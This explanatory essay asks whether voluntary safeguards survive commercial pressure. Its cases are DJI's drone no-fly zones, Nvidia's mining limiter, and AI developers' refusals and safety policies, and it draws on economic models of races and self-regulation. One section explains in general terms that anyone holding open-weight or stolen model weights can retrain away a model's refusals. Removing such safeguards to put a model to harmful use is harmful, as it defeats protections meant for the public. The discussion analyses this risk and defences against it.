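# Whether voluntary safeguards by drone makers, chip makers and AI developers last under commercial pressure

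## Voluntary safeguards and how they can be withdrawn

Some companies restrict what customers can do with their products even though no law requires it. In 2013 the Chinese drone maker DJI introduced software to keep its drones away from airports, prisons and government buildings. DJI (2025) described this software as a voluntary safety feature. Nvidia, which makes graphics chips, limited how fast some of its cards could mine cryptocurrency so that more of them would reach gamers. AI developers train their models to decline certain requests, and several have published promises about what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. What keeps these voluntary restrictions in place once they start to lose a company money or customers, or slow it down?

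A *voluntary safeguard* is a restriction that a company places on its own product or conduct to limit harm, without being legally required to. A *mandate* is a legal duty to have or keep a safeguard, backed by a penalty or a ban on sale. DJI's system used geofencing, software that compares a drone's position with a map and limits where it can fly. Gizmodo pointed out that no law required it. Regulators had more than a decade to require it but, as DJI noted, they chose other tools, such as a radio broadcast that works like a licence plate for drones.

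Promises made to a government can look like mandates but still be voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pact on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the result as more self-regulation. The pact is only morally binding and carries no penalty, so whatever the companies do under it still counts as voluntary. A company can also have legal obligations and voluntary commitments at the same time. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic (2026) addresses those requirements in public compliance documents, but still calls its main safety policy a voluntary framework.

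Restrictions also differ in whether users can override them. A *hard block* stops the product from doing something until the vendor, the company that makes or supplies it, unlocks it. A *dismissable warning* is a notice the user can acknowledge and ignore. Under DJI's old no-fly zones, American pilots who had official permission to fly near an airport still had to apply to DJI and wait for a manual review. Since January 2025, DJI has shown such pilots a dismissable warning instead, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*.

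### Four places to put a safeguard

How easily a vendor can withdraw a safeguard, and whether anyone finds out, depends a good deal on the form it takes. It may be a lock in a device, a limit in a driver or firmware, a refusal trained into a model, or a written promise.

DJI's no-fly zones were a lock in a device, but DJI controls the map and can remove the lock from every drone that takes updates. American pilots connected their flight app to the internet and clicked "Update" on a notification, which replaced DJI's own data with official data from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. About nine years earlier, an update had served the opposite purpose. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) reported an update to the geofencing at a time when close calls between drones and airliners were rising.

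Outsiders notice quickly when a vendor removes a lock like this, since any pilot near an airport can see that the app no longer stops the flight. DJI also announced the change. A vendor could restore the lock by sending out the old map as an update, but owners would have to agree to install an update that restricts where they can fly. A hard block also needs staff to handle exceptions, and DJI (2025) planned to retire its unlocking service in early 2026. The longer a vendor goes without that staff, the more of the old system it would have to rebuild.

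Nvidia put its mining limiter in a driver, the software a computer uses to control its graphics card. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) explained that the driver for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halve the hash rate, the number of calculations a processor performs per second when mining. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware (the software stored on the card itself) checked one another so that users could not remove the limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia: RTX 3060 vBIOS Prevents Removal of Hash Rate Limiter*.

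A vendor can lift a limit on a graphics card's mining speed by publishing a new driver, without telling anyone. In October 2022 a card owner ran a mining benchmark on Nvidia's latest driver and got twice the usual hash rate. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) recorded that the release notes did not mention a change. Most buyers of gaming cards never mine, so only people who measured the hash rate were likely to notice.

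A driver limit is harder to restore than to remove. In March 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the full limit on Ethereum mining. It withdrew the driver, but miners already had copies. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that cards shipped from the middle of May would not work with the older drivers. Cards already in people's computers could still use the faulty one. The new cards carried no new label, so buyers could not tell from the box which version they were getting.

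Developers train AI models to refuse certain requests. Unlike a list that someone can open and read, this tendency to refuse is spread through the model's *weights*, the mathematical parameters that turn an input into an answer. Some developers also add separate filters. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers on its models' inputs and outputs to catch material on chemical and biological weapons. When a vendor hosts the model, which means running it on computers that the vendor controls, it can tighten or loosen these safeguards for every user with equal ease by retraining the model or adjusting the filter.

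It is hard to notice when a model's refusals have weakened, because an answer it gives today doesn't reveal that it would have declined the same question last month. Showing the change requires saved answers from the earlier version to the same questions, and outsiders can't collect those once the vendor retires that version.

No technical mechanism enforces a written promise, and the company that made it can remove it by publishing a new text. The promise may be a usage policy, which sets contract terms on what customers may use a model for, or a safety policy, in which a developer publicly describes the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a government-commissioned review of research, reports that twelve companies published or updated safety policies in 2025.

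In principle, promises are the easiest safeguard for outsiders to track, because the text is public. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions of the company's safety policy issued between September 2023 and July 2026. For several of them, Anthropic (2026) also posted a redline, a copy with the changes marked. The list has no redline for version 3.0, the comprehensive rewrite of February 2026, so readers have to compare the old and new texts themselves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) similarly records safety goals that the company has completed or altered. Outsiders still have to read these documents to notice the changes. A third-party review found that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols, in the words of Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments,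 study finds* (2026).

A company can restore a promise it has withdrawn, but people may not trust it as they did the original. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if adequate protections were not ready in time. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that commitment. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw this as a broken commitment, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. If Anthropic reinstated the pledge, those outsiders would have little reason to rely on it.

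A company can also hold back without having promised to. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even where its policy did not require it to. On 30 November it delayed its next model by six weeks to develop new protections (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A company's management can end that kind of delay whenever it chooses.

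### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A vendor can fix a model's refusals only while it controls the copies that people use. Bengio and colleagues place AI models on a scale of access. The scale starts with models that nobody outside the company can use, followed by models that people reach through an app or a programming interface. Some vendors also let customers train a hosted model further. In all these cases the vendor keeps the weights and can monitor use and send a fix to everybody at once.

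An *open-weight model*, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer can train it to refuse certain requests, as vendors of hosted models do, but anyone with a copy can train it further, which can undo the refusals. Many users have neither the skill nor a reason to do this, but Bengio and colleagues are concerned about the few who are highly motivated.

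A vendor cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which deters casual users but not someone determined, who can find the model on another site or may already have a copy. The vendor can publish a corrected or stricter version, but it cannot make anyone install it, and companies that have built products on the old version keep its flaws until they switch. Nvidia had the same problem on a smaller scale with the driver it released by accident, though it could at least change the next batch of cards.

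Researchers are trying to make open-weight safeguards harder to remove. One approach is to filter harmful material out of the training data so that the model learns less dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that this resists tampering ten times as well as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. OpenAI used some of the newer techniques on the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and reported that even versions testers had deliberately retrained for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. Other research has shown that bad actors can still disable safeguards by retraining, and testers do not yet have a reliable way to judge how well a defence will withstand real attackers. For now, the developer of an open-weight model has to make any effective safety decisions before releasing it.

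Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip its refusals, and such models make up a large part of the field. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Openness also has benefits, since researchers can inspect the models, and people who can't afford to train their own can adapt them, for instance to languages that large companies neglect. Someone who stole a hosted model's weights could strip its refusals in the same way, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025.

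### Weakening without disappearing

When pilots and commentators objected to DJI's January 2025 change to its geofencing system, the company replied that the system "has also not been removed". This was true, because the maps and alerts were still in the app. A survey that recorded only whether DJI had a geofencing system would therefore have shown no change. Tracking a safeguard over time requires measuring four things.

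A safeguard's *presence* is whether it exists, and its *strength* is what it prevents and how much effort it takes to bypass. DJI's system remained present but lost most of its strength when DJI replaced a block that took an application and a review to lift with a notice that pilots could dismiss. A safeguard can also be partial from the start. Nvidia's limiter cut the card's mining performance by about half but still allowed mining.

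*Coverage* means the products, places and people the safeguard applies to. Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* made clear that when Nvidia extended its limiter to three more models of card in 2021, the limit applied only to newly made cards, not to those customers had already bought. DJI scaled back its no-fly zones country by country over almost two years. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote in its safety policy that set out which insiders its standard for protecting model weights did not cover. The standard had excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control, and the new footnote excluded theft by any sophisticated insider. Anthropic kept the standard's name and called the revision minor.

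*Enforcement* is whether anyone checks that the safeguard is working, and what happens if it isn't. A hard block makes the check automatic, but someone has to check a promise, and it is usually the company that made it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its voluntary commitments and disclosed several lapses, including a round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be right, but the company was deciding the consequences of its own lapse. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

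The four measures can change in different directions. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite weakened its policy by dropping the commitment to pause, which had been the strongest part, but increased checking by introducing regular public risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

### Main cases, 2013 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | DJI introduces geofencing on its drones | DJI |
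| November 2015 | DJI updates its geofencing | Leswing |
| February 2021 | Nvidia announces a mining limit on the RTX 3060 | Wuebbling |
| March 2021 | Nvidia accidentally releases a driver without the full limit | Smith |
| October 2022 | Nvidia reportedly removes the limit in a driver update | TechPowerUp |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first safety policy | Anthropic |
| January 2024 | DJI begins turning no-fly zones into warnings in the UK and parts of the EU | DJI |
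| January 2025 | DJI makes the same change in the United States | DJI |
| November 2025 | DJI begins extending the change to all remaining countries | DJI |
| February 2026 | Anthropic replaces its safety policy and drops the commitment to pause | GovAI |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House commitments | Duball |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model by six weeks | Johnson |

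## Why a company keeps or drops a safeguard

A voluntary safeguard costs its vendor something every year, so sooner or later someone in the company will ask whether it is worth keeping. A simple rule captures the decision. The company keeps the safeguard while

*B + pL > C + sM*

On the left, *B* is the company's own yearly benefit from the safeguard, such as goodwill or fewer accidents. *p* is the chance that dropping the safeguard brings a penalty, such as a fine, a lawsuit, a boycott or a burdensome new law, and *L* is the size of that penalty. On the right, *C* is the yearly cost of running the safeguard, *s* is the share of customers the company loses because of it, and *M* is the yearly profit from all its customers.

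Suppose a vendor gains $2 million a year from a safeguard and would run a 10% risk (*p*) of a $100 million penalty if it dropped it. The safeguard costs $5 million a year to run and drives away customers who bring in 1% of the vendor's $500 million profit. Keeping the safeguard is therefore worth $12 million (2 + 10) and costs $10 million (5 + 5), so the vendor keeps it. If regulators lose interest and *p* falls to 2%, the safeguard is worth only $4 million (2 + 2) and still costs $10 million, so the vendor drops it, even though the safeguard works as well as before and the danger hasn't changed. The vendor breaks even when *p* is 8%.

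Harm to the public counts in this rule only if it affects the company through *B* or *pL*. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why AI companies may bear less of that harm than companies in older industries. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they won't pay more for a safer one. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. And a company can't pay out more than it has, which caps *L* however large the disaster. Goodwill may also be worth little. An article from Stanford University's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) mentions evidence that consumers are sensitive to price and care little about corporate responsibility.

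In practice, nobody knows *p* to within a few percentage points, and managers who want to prevent harm may keep a safeguard that loses money. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, find it implausible that companies care only about profit, and assume it mainly to study a bad case. A manager's conscience can count as part of *B*, but the company may lose that part when the manager leaves.

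A mandate raises *p*, provided that someone enforces it, because dropping the safeguard now breaks the law. It also lowers *s*, because rivals must install the same safeguard and customers who dislike it have fewer places to go. If the vendor in the example lost no customers, it would keep its safeguard whenever *p* was above 3%, instead of 8%. In practice, some customers will still find a foreign seller or an older product that the law doesn't cover.

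### What happens when a rival can go first

Suppose two such companies, Alder and Birch, both have the safeguard, and *p* is 4%. If only one drops it, that company gains customers worth $5 million a year from the other. Keeping the safeguard costs each company a net $3 million a year (running cost minus benefit). Dropping it costs $4 million in expected penalties. The table shows each company's yearly result in millions of dollars, again with invented numbers.

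| | Birch keeps it | Birch drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps it | Alder −3, Birch −3 | Alder −8, Birch +1 |
| Alder drops it | Alder +1, Birch −8 | Alder −4, Birch −4 |

Alder does better by dropping the safeguard, whatever Birch does. If Birch keeps it, Alder gains $1 million by dropping it instead of losing $3 million. If Birch drops it, Alder loses $4 million instead of $8 million. Birch faces the same choice, so both drop it and lose $4 million each, though they would have lost only $3 million each if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

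With these numbers, the dilemma exists only when *p* is between 3% and 8%. Above 8%, each company keeps the safeguard whatever its rival does. Below 3%, both companies are better off without it, and only the public loses. In the middle range, a law binding both companies would leave both richer, which helps explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft's call for rules requiring companies to reduce the risks of facial recognition.

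Companies also compete year after year, which makes it easier to keep a safeguard. If Alder drops its safeguard and Birch does the same a year later, Alder gains $4 million in the first year and is then $1 million a year worse off than if both had kept theirs. By the sixth year, its losses exceed its gain. A patient company might therefore keep the safeguard if it expects its rival to notice a withdrawal and respond.

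Trust matters too, but only when a company's best choice depends on what its rival does. In the table, Alder should drop the safeguard even if it is certain that Birch will keep it. Suppose instead that criticism costs a company a further $5 million if it alone drops the safeguard. If Birch keeps the safeguard, Alder would then get −4 by dropping it and −3 by keeping it. Alder should keep the safeguard if it is more than 80% confident that Birch will do so. Askell and colleagues list five things that make this kind of cooperation more likely: more trust, a bigger gain when both sides cooperate, a smaller loss for a company whose rival cheats, a smaller reward for cheating, and a bigger loss when both cheat.

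A dominant vendor can escape the dilemma if its customers have no good alternative, because *s* is then close to zero. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about technology races: the further ahead a front-runner is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. But dominance doesn't reduce the safeguard's running cost, and it weakens one of the reasons for having the safeguard, since customers who want a safer product can't go elsewhere either. A dominant vendor can afford a safeguard more easily than its smaller rivals can, but it may still choose not to have one.

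### Safeguards meant to head off a law

The penalty in the rule may be a law that does not exist yet. Companies sometimes restrain themselves so that legislators see no need to act, and economists have studied this mostly for pollution. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator that offers a polluter a voluntary deal while legislation remains possible. With a single firm, there is always a deal that both sides prefer to legislation, and the firm generally agrees to cut more pollution when the law is more likely.

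*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that because political campaigns are costly for consumers, an industry can restrain itself just enough that campaigning for a law no longer seems worth the trouble. The paper's evidence on toxic chemicals fits this account, since firms cut their releases when membership of conservation groups rose.

A company that adopted a safeguard to prevent a law has less reason to keep it once the law becomes unlikely. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, shows how this works when no court can enforce the deal, as is usually the case. The regulator's only punishment is to seek a law later, so a polluter keeps its promise only while doing so costs no more than the law and the lobbying over it would, with both discounted because they lie in the future. A company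 that cares little about future costs may even sign a deal it doesn't intend to honour, just to delay the law. Lobbying further weakens the arrangement because a company can expect easily swayed legislators to pass a mild law, which is a weaker threat.

In *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, Lyon and Maxwell (2004) found that companies sometimes do less voluntarily when a law becomes more likely. When a bill has little chance of passing, a small voluntary step is enough to deter campaigners from pushing for it. When the bill is almost certain to pass if they campaign, the industry will do a great deal to deter them. In between, deterring them costs too much, and the industry gambles on the bill failing. Voluntary action could therefore end altogether if the threat of a law fell from near-certain to moderate.

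Lyon and Maxwell also assume that a company can't reverse a voluntary action once it has paid for it. The assumption fits a factory that has installed expensive equipment to clean its exhaust, and such a factory may keep polluting less long after politicians lose interest. But a vendor can replace a graphics driver, a drone's map or a written policy, so software safeguards should be more sensitive than such pollution controls to a fading threat of regulation.

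When an industry has several companies, one can free-ride, benefiting from another's restraint without sharing the cost. Segerson and Miceli found that this makes a voluntary deal less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2003) are more hopeful in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*. In their example, two firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants to reduce the total to 16 units and threatens a tax that would leave each firm with $64. If both firms cut to 8 units, each earns $96. If one refuses, the other still prefers to meet the industry's target alone by cutting to 6 units, because it would earn $84 instead of the $64 left after the tax.

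That result requires that one firm can make up for the other, which is possible when the regulator cares only about total emissions. This is much harder with product safeguards. A drone maker that blocks its own drones near airports can't block its rival's, and a careful AI developer can't make another developer's model refuse a dangerous request. If the regulator wants every product to be safe, a single company that holds out can cause all of them to be regulated, so the careful ones gain less from their restraint. Segerson (2013), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection and Resource Management*, reviewed the economic literature and concluded that voluntary approaches can work in some contexts if carefully designed, and probably won't otherwise.

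### Races to build AI

AI developers compete to be first as well as to win customers, and safety work can slow them down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team. *Enmity*, *e*, measures how much each team minds losing. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

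When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ/(en)*, up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Halving the enmity *e* between two teams removes the risk, because neither gains enough from winning to justify reducing safety.

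If the teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. The leader therefore takes full precautions when it is far ahead and very few when a rival is close behind. For two teams with the same values as before, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities can be dangerous in itself.

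*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high, self-interest can lead them to slow down without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. Restraint is harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

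The two models differ on information mainly because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other. Real AI companies can respond, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model. But that model also assumes both firms see the danger the same way, and real developers disagree about it. A company that thinks the risk is small will want to race even if its rival would rather slow down.

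*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much a lab can achieve by slowing down alone. It follows three labs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If all three adopt a common limit on the share of computing power that goes to research, they take 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partially, and the industry gets only some of the benefit. Gan also considers September's White House pact, which sets no limit on speed. Its audits could lower the risk, but in the model it does not slow the race.

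Gan's numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose a value for the labs' eagerness to win that makes them race at the assumed speed. The comparison between one lab's restraint and a common rule is more useful than the exact figures, though it also depends on how the model divides the prize.

There is some evidence that people behave as the race models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Companies may behave differently from people playing a game, because they have boards, lawyers and reputations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence on how well developers' shared voluntary measures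 work in the long run.

Askell and colleagues argue that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. They point out that being first isn't always an advantage, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Drug companies also race to market, but regulation and liability stop them from cutting safety below a certain level. Where AI companies don't face such laws, Askell and colleagues suggest that they correct false beliefs about one another's interests, work together on safety research, open more of their work to oversight and reward those who meet high standards. These steps could increase trust and reduce the reward for cheating, but they would do less to restrain a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated. Gan notes a worry within the industry that a lab that slows down will lose its commercial lead, and Anthropic has made a version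 of that argument in connection with its safety policy.

### When a company is right to drop a safeguard

A company can be justified in dropping a safeguard, since some stop being useful and some never worked. Keeping a safeguard after the danger has passed only annoys people, and companies would be slower to try safeguards if they could never withdraw them. Three tests help to separate a justified withdrawal from one that merely suits the company.

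A vendor that says the danger has shrunk should be able to point to evidence, preferably gathered by someone else. A lack of accidents while the safeguard was running isn't enough, because the safeguard may have prevented them. Better evidence would come from a place or product that never had the safeguard, or from a small trial withdrawal.

A company may drop a safeguard because a new law, a better technology or another company's product now does the same job. The substitute should already be working when the company removes the old safeguard, and it should be comparable in strength, coverage and enforcement. For instance, a system that helps the police find an offender afterwards doesn't fully replace one that prevented the offence.

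*Did only the vendor's costs and sales change?* If so, the vendor has saved money by leaving other people with a risk it used to reduce. The invented vendor at the start fails on all three counts because the danger was the same, nothing replaced the safeguard, and only the chance of a penalty changed.

Lost sales can be a sign that a safeguard works badly. Customers may leave because it keeps blocking things they have a right to do, which harms them as well as the vendor. If it blocks a thousand lawful users for every criminal, dropping it may be reasonable, although the vendor could first try to make it more precise.

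The hardest case is a vendor whose rivals have already dropped the same safeguard. It can argue that anyone planning harm will now use a rival's product, so keeping the safeguard loses it customers and protects nobody. This is sometimes true, and it would count under the first test, because the safeguard no longer reduces the danger. But the vendor needs evidence that people planning harm do switch. Evidence that ordinary customers switch proves very little, since they may be leaving for reasons unrelated to misuse.

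## DJI's no-fly zones and the cost of running them

DJI faced less competition than most vendors. Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* puts its share of the global consumer drone market at an estimated 90%. DJI still gave up its no-fly zones after more than ten years. It described pressure from customers who resented the delays and from the growing work of reviewing their requests to fly.

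### How the system stopped a drone

DJI called the system GEO, short for Geospatial Environment Online. The drone checked its position by GPS, as Fortune (2015) explained, and what it did next depended on the type of zone it was in or near. DJI's *Airport GEO Zones* gives the layout around airports for models such as the Mavic and the Phantom 4:

| Zone | Area | What the drone did |
|---|---|---|
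| Restricted | A rectangle 1.2 km wide, covering the runway and 3 km beyond each end | Refused to take off or enter |
| Altitude | Two areas fanning out from the rectangle, the first 3.6 km long and the second 8.4 km | Stayed below 60 metres in the first and 150 metres in the second |
| Authorization | An oval made from 4 km semicircles at each end of the runway | Refused to take off until the pilot unlocked the zone |
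| Enhanced warning | A further 2 km around the oval | Flew once the pilot pressed "Confirm" |

According to DJI's *Unlock Flyzone Sample*, a guide for software developers, a drone slowed and hovered at the edge of a restricted zone, and the pilot could not fly it any further with the control sticks. A drone that strayed in without a GPS signal landed automatically when the signal returned. Warning zones farther out only displayed a message. Heliports and private airstrips triggered a warning at most.

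When DJI (2015) announced GEO, pilots could unlock an authorization zone themselves by verifying an account with a payment card or phone number, so that investigators could trace the flight if something went wrong. At first nobody could unlock a restricted zone, but by 2018 pilots could apply to DJI, and an employee reviewed each application. Public agencies had to apply too. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, a guide from the state of Colorado, gives fire and police departments a sample letter to DJI promising that only certified pilots would fly.

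A determined pilot could defeat the system. In *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying*, an interview for the technology site The Verge, Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, told Hollister that a pilot could disable the GPS or wrap it in tin foil. He said the zones had mainly kept newcomers out of places they shouldn't be. That is a more modest goal than stopping terrorists or smugglers, but it is useful if most dangerous flights are mistakes.

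### Public alarm, and a law that never came

In January 2015 a DJI drone crashed in the grounds of the White House. Within days DJI announced an update that would disable its drones within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington and add no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports (Kedmey, 2015, *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash*).

In June 2015 Senators Dianne Feinstein and Chuck Schumer introduced the Consumer Drone Safety Act, which would have let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require geofencing and safeguards against tampering. It would also have made manufacturers update drones they had already sold, where feasible. Feinstein (2015) praised DJI's Washington update but pointed out that the FAA had no power to make other manufacturers do the same.

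Schumer tried again in September with an amendment to a bill funding the FAA. The amendment would have required every drone sold or operated in the United States to have software preventing flight within two miles of an airport or above 500 feet (Balsamo, 2015, *Schumer wants to keep drones way from airports, major events*). The Hill's *Schumer moves to require geo-fencing on drones* called the bill "must-pass" because Congress had to renew the agency's funding.

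The requirement shrank as the funding bill moved through Congress. By March 2016, the Senate version asked the FAA and the government's standards institute to work with industry on which safety technologies manufacturers should build into drones. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Section-by-Section Analysis* (2016) does not mention geofencing in describing this provision. The July 2016 compromise relied on other tools, including standards for identifying drones remotely, a $6 million programme to detect drones around airports, and a $20,000 penalty for interfering with emergency crews. McNabb (2016), in *Short-Term FAA Compromise Dumps on Drones*, complained that Congress was still worrying about airports when technical fixes such as DJI's geofencing already existed.

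DJI announced GEO in November 2015, two months after Schumer's amendment. The new system covered prisons and power plants for the first time, but it also let pilots unlock many areas that the old one had closed. Brendan Schulman, the DJI executive who led its development, said that in most cases "strict geofencing is the wrong approach", and DJI opposed a legal requirement. The timing fits the theory that companies restrain themselves to head off a law, but doesn't prove it, because DJI had blocked flights over Washington before either proposal and said it had been working on GEO since the summer.

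DJI tightened the zones again after drone sightings disrupted London's Gatwick airport. The Verge's *DJI will toughen up airport geofencing after recent drone disruption* described a larger, three-dimensional no-fly zone, shaped like a bow tie, for major European airports. After both the White House crash and this disruption, DJI responded to public alarm by adding restrictions that no law required.

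### From no-fly zones to warnings

DJI began the withdrawal in January 2024 in European countries whose official drone maps met existing technical standards, including the UK, Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries were due to follow in January 2025. DJI reportedly kept mandatory no-fly zones around UK airports, according to The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*.

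On 13 January 2025, DJI changed every restricted zone in the United States to an enhanced warning zone, which removed the hard blocks around the White House, military bases and nuclear plants. When The Verge asked which American locations DJI would still block its drones from entering, the company answered "Not applicable".

On 17 November 2025 DJI began extending the change to "all remaining international markets", starting with consumer and business drones. Agricultural drones were to follow through firmware updates from December. DJI's published plan ended with retiring the unlock service in early 2026, since pilots would no longer have any no-fly zones to unlock.

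### DJI's reasons

DJI's simplest argument was that nobody had required it to run its no-fly zones. Regulators relied instead on tools such as automated flight approvals and Remote ID, a radio broadcast of the drone's identity and position.

Hollister suggested to Welsh that regulators might not have required geofencing because DJI, which made most of the drones, already provided it. Welsh replied that it wouldn't make sense for a regulator to let French and American drones fly anywhere just because the largest manufacturer restricted its own. He suspected that regulators had looked at the idea and seen how complicated it was. Both explanations are guesses about the regulators' motives. But if Hollister is even partly right, DJI's safeguard helped prevent a legal requirement, and DJI later gave the lack of that requirement as a reason for dropping the safeguard.

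DJI also argued that pilots, not manufacturers, are legally responsible for where they fly. Welsh compared a drone to a Cessna, a small plane that doesn't stop its pilot from entering forbidden airspace. But a Cessna pilot needs a licence and many hours of training, while Welsh himself said that someone could buy a DJI drone in a shop and be flying 30 minutes later.

A more practical complaint was that DJI's map didn't match the law. DJI based its airport zones on an international standard, and said they did not always match the FAA's data, which left pilots unsure where they could fly. The Swiss aviation office, BAZL, had also warned pilots in *Geofencing DJI* (2023) that the manufacturer's restrictions might differ from national rules. The mismatch is a good reason to replace the map, but it doesn't explain why DJI also removed the blocks. In another article, *DJI claims its decision to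 let drones fly in dangerous areas*, The Verge asked whether DJI could have used the FAA's data and kept its no-fly zones.

DJI's strongest reason was delay. Welsh estimated that about half of American urban areas lie in controlled airspace, where a pilot needs the FAA's permission. A roof surveyor might get that permission instantly for a set period, then lose the job while waiting for DJI to unlock the drone. DJI tried to process unlock requests within an hour, at any time of day, but an hour is a long time for a rescue team. Welsh said firefighters often got stuck when they travelled to help at a disaster outside their usual area.

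Wayne Baker, who works with emergency services for DJI, told Hollister that some police and fire agencies ran into the restrictions daily or weekly. DJI had set up a programme to speed up the process for approved organisations, but pilots still had trouble when they moved to another area or changed their logins. Neither Baker nor Welsh could point to a death or injury caused by a delay, though Baker said it was reasonable to infer that delays had reduced some victims' chances. DJI keeps a map of more than 1,000 rescues involving drones since 2013, which is good evidence that drones save lives but little evidence of how many more people they would have saved without the blocks.

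### What the reviews cost DJI

Welsh told Hollister that the burden on DJI's staff "had been growing exponentially" and that the company had expanded its resources considerably to keep up. He said he didn't think cost savings had ever really been a focus. Hollister still concluded that DJI stood to save some money on staffing.

These claims are compatible, because a company can withdraw a service that has become a nuisance to run even if nobody set out to cut the budget. But the rising workload matters whatever DJI's managers were thinking, because a hard block with exceptions becomes more expensive to run as DJI sells more drones. Each new roofer, film crew or fire department that bought one could generate unlock requests for years, whereas a warning that users can dismiss costs almost nothing extra per customer.

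Customers also pressed DJI to remove the blocks. Welsh said these requests came mainly from government users and dated back to the system's early days. He suggested that people whose car refused to drive somewhere they had permission to go would switch brands or complain loudly. DJI's customers had fewer alternatives than car buyers, so complaints were probably a bigger problem than lost sales. DJI faced little risk of punishment for removing the blocks. Welsh said the company had talked informally with the FAA and European regulators, and summed up their attitude as "You chose to do it. Therefore, you can choose to remove it."

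### Evidence that the blocks worked

Schulman, who had left DJI by then, criticised the American change. He wrote on X that there was substantial evidence over the years that geofencing contributed significantly to aviation safety, and that removing it could have an enormous impact, especially among pilots who knew little about airspace restrictions. His criticism is consistent with his opposition to strict geofencing in 2015. The system he designed let pilots unlock areas of moderate risk and kept hard blocks for the most sensitive ones, and in 2025 he was defending this "risk-based approach".

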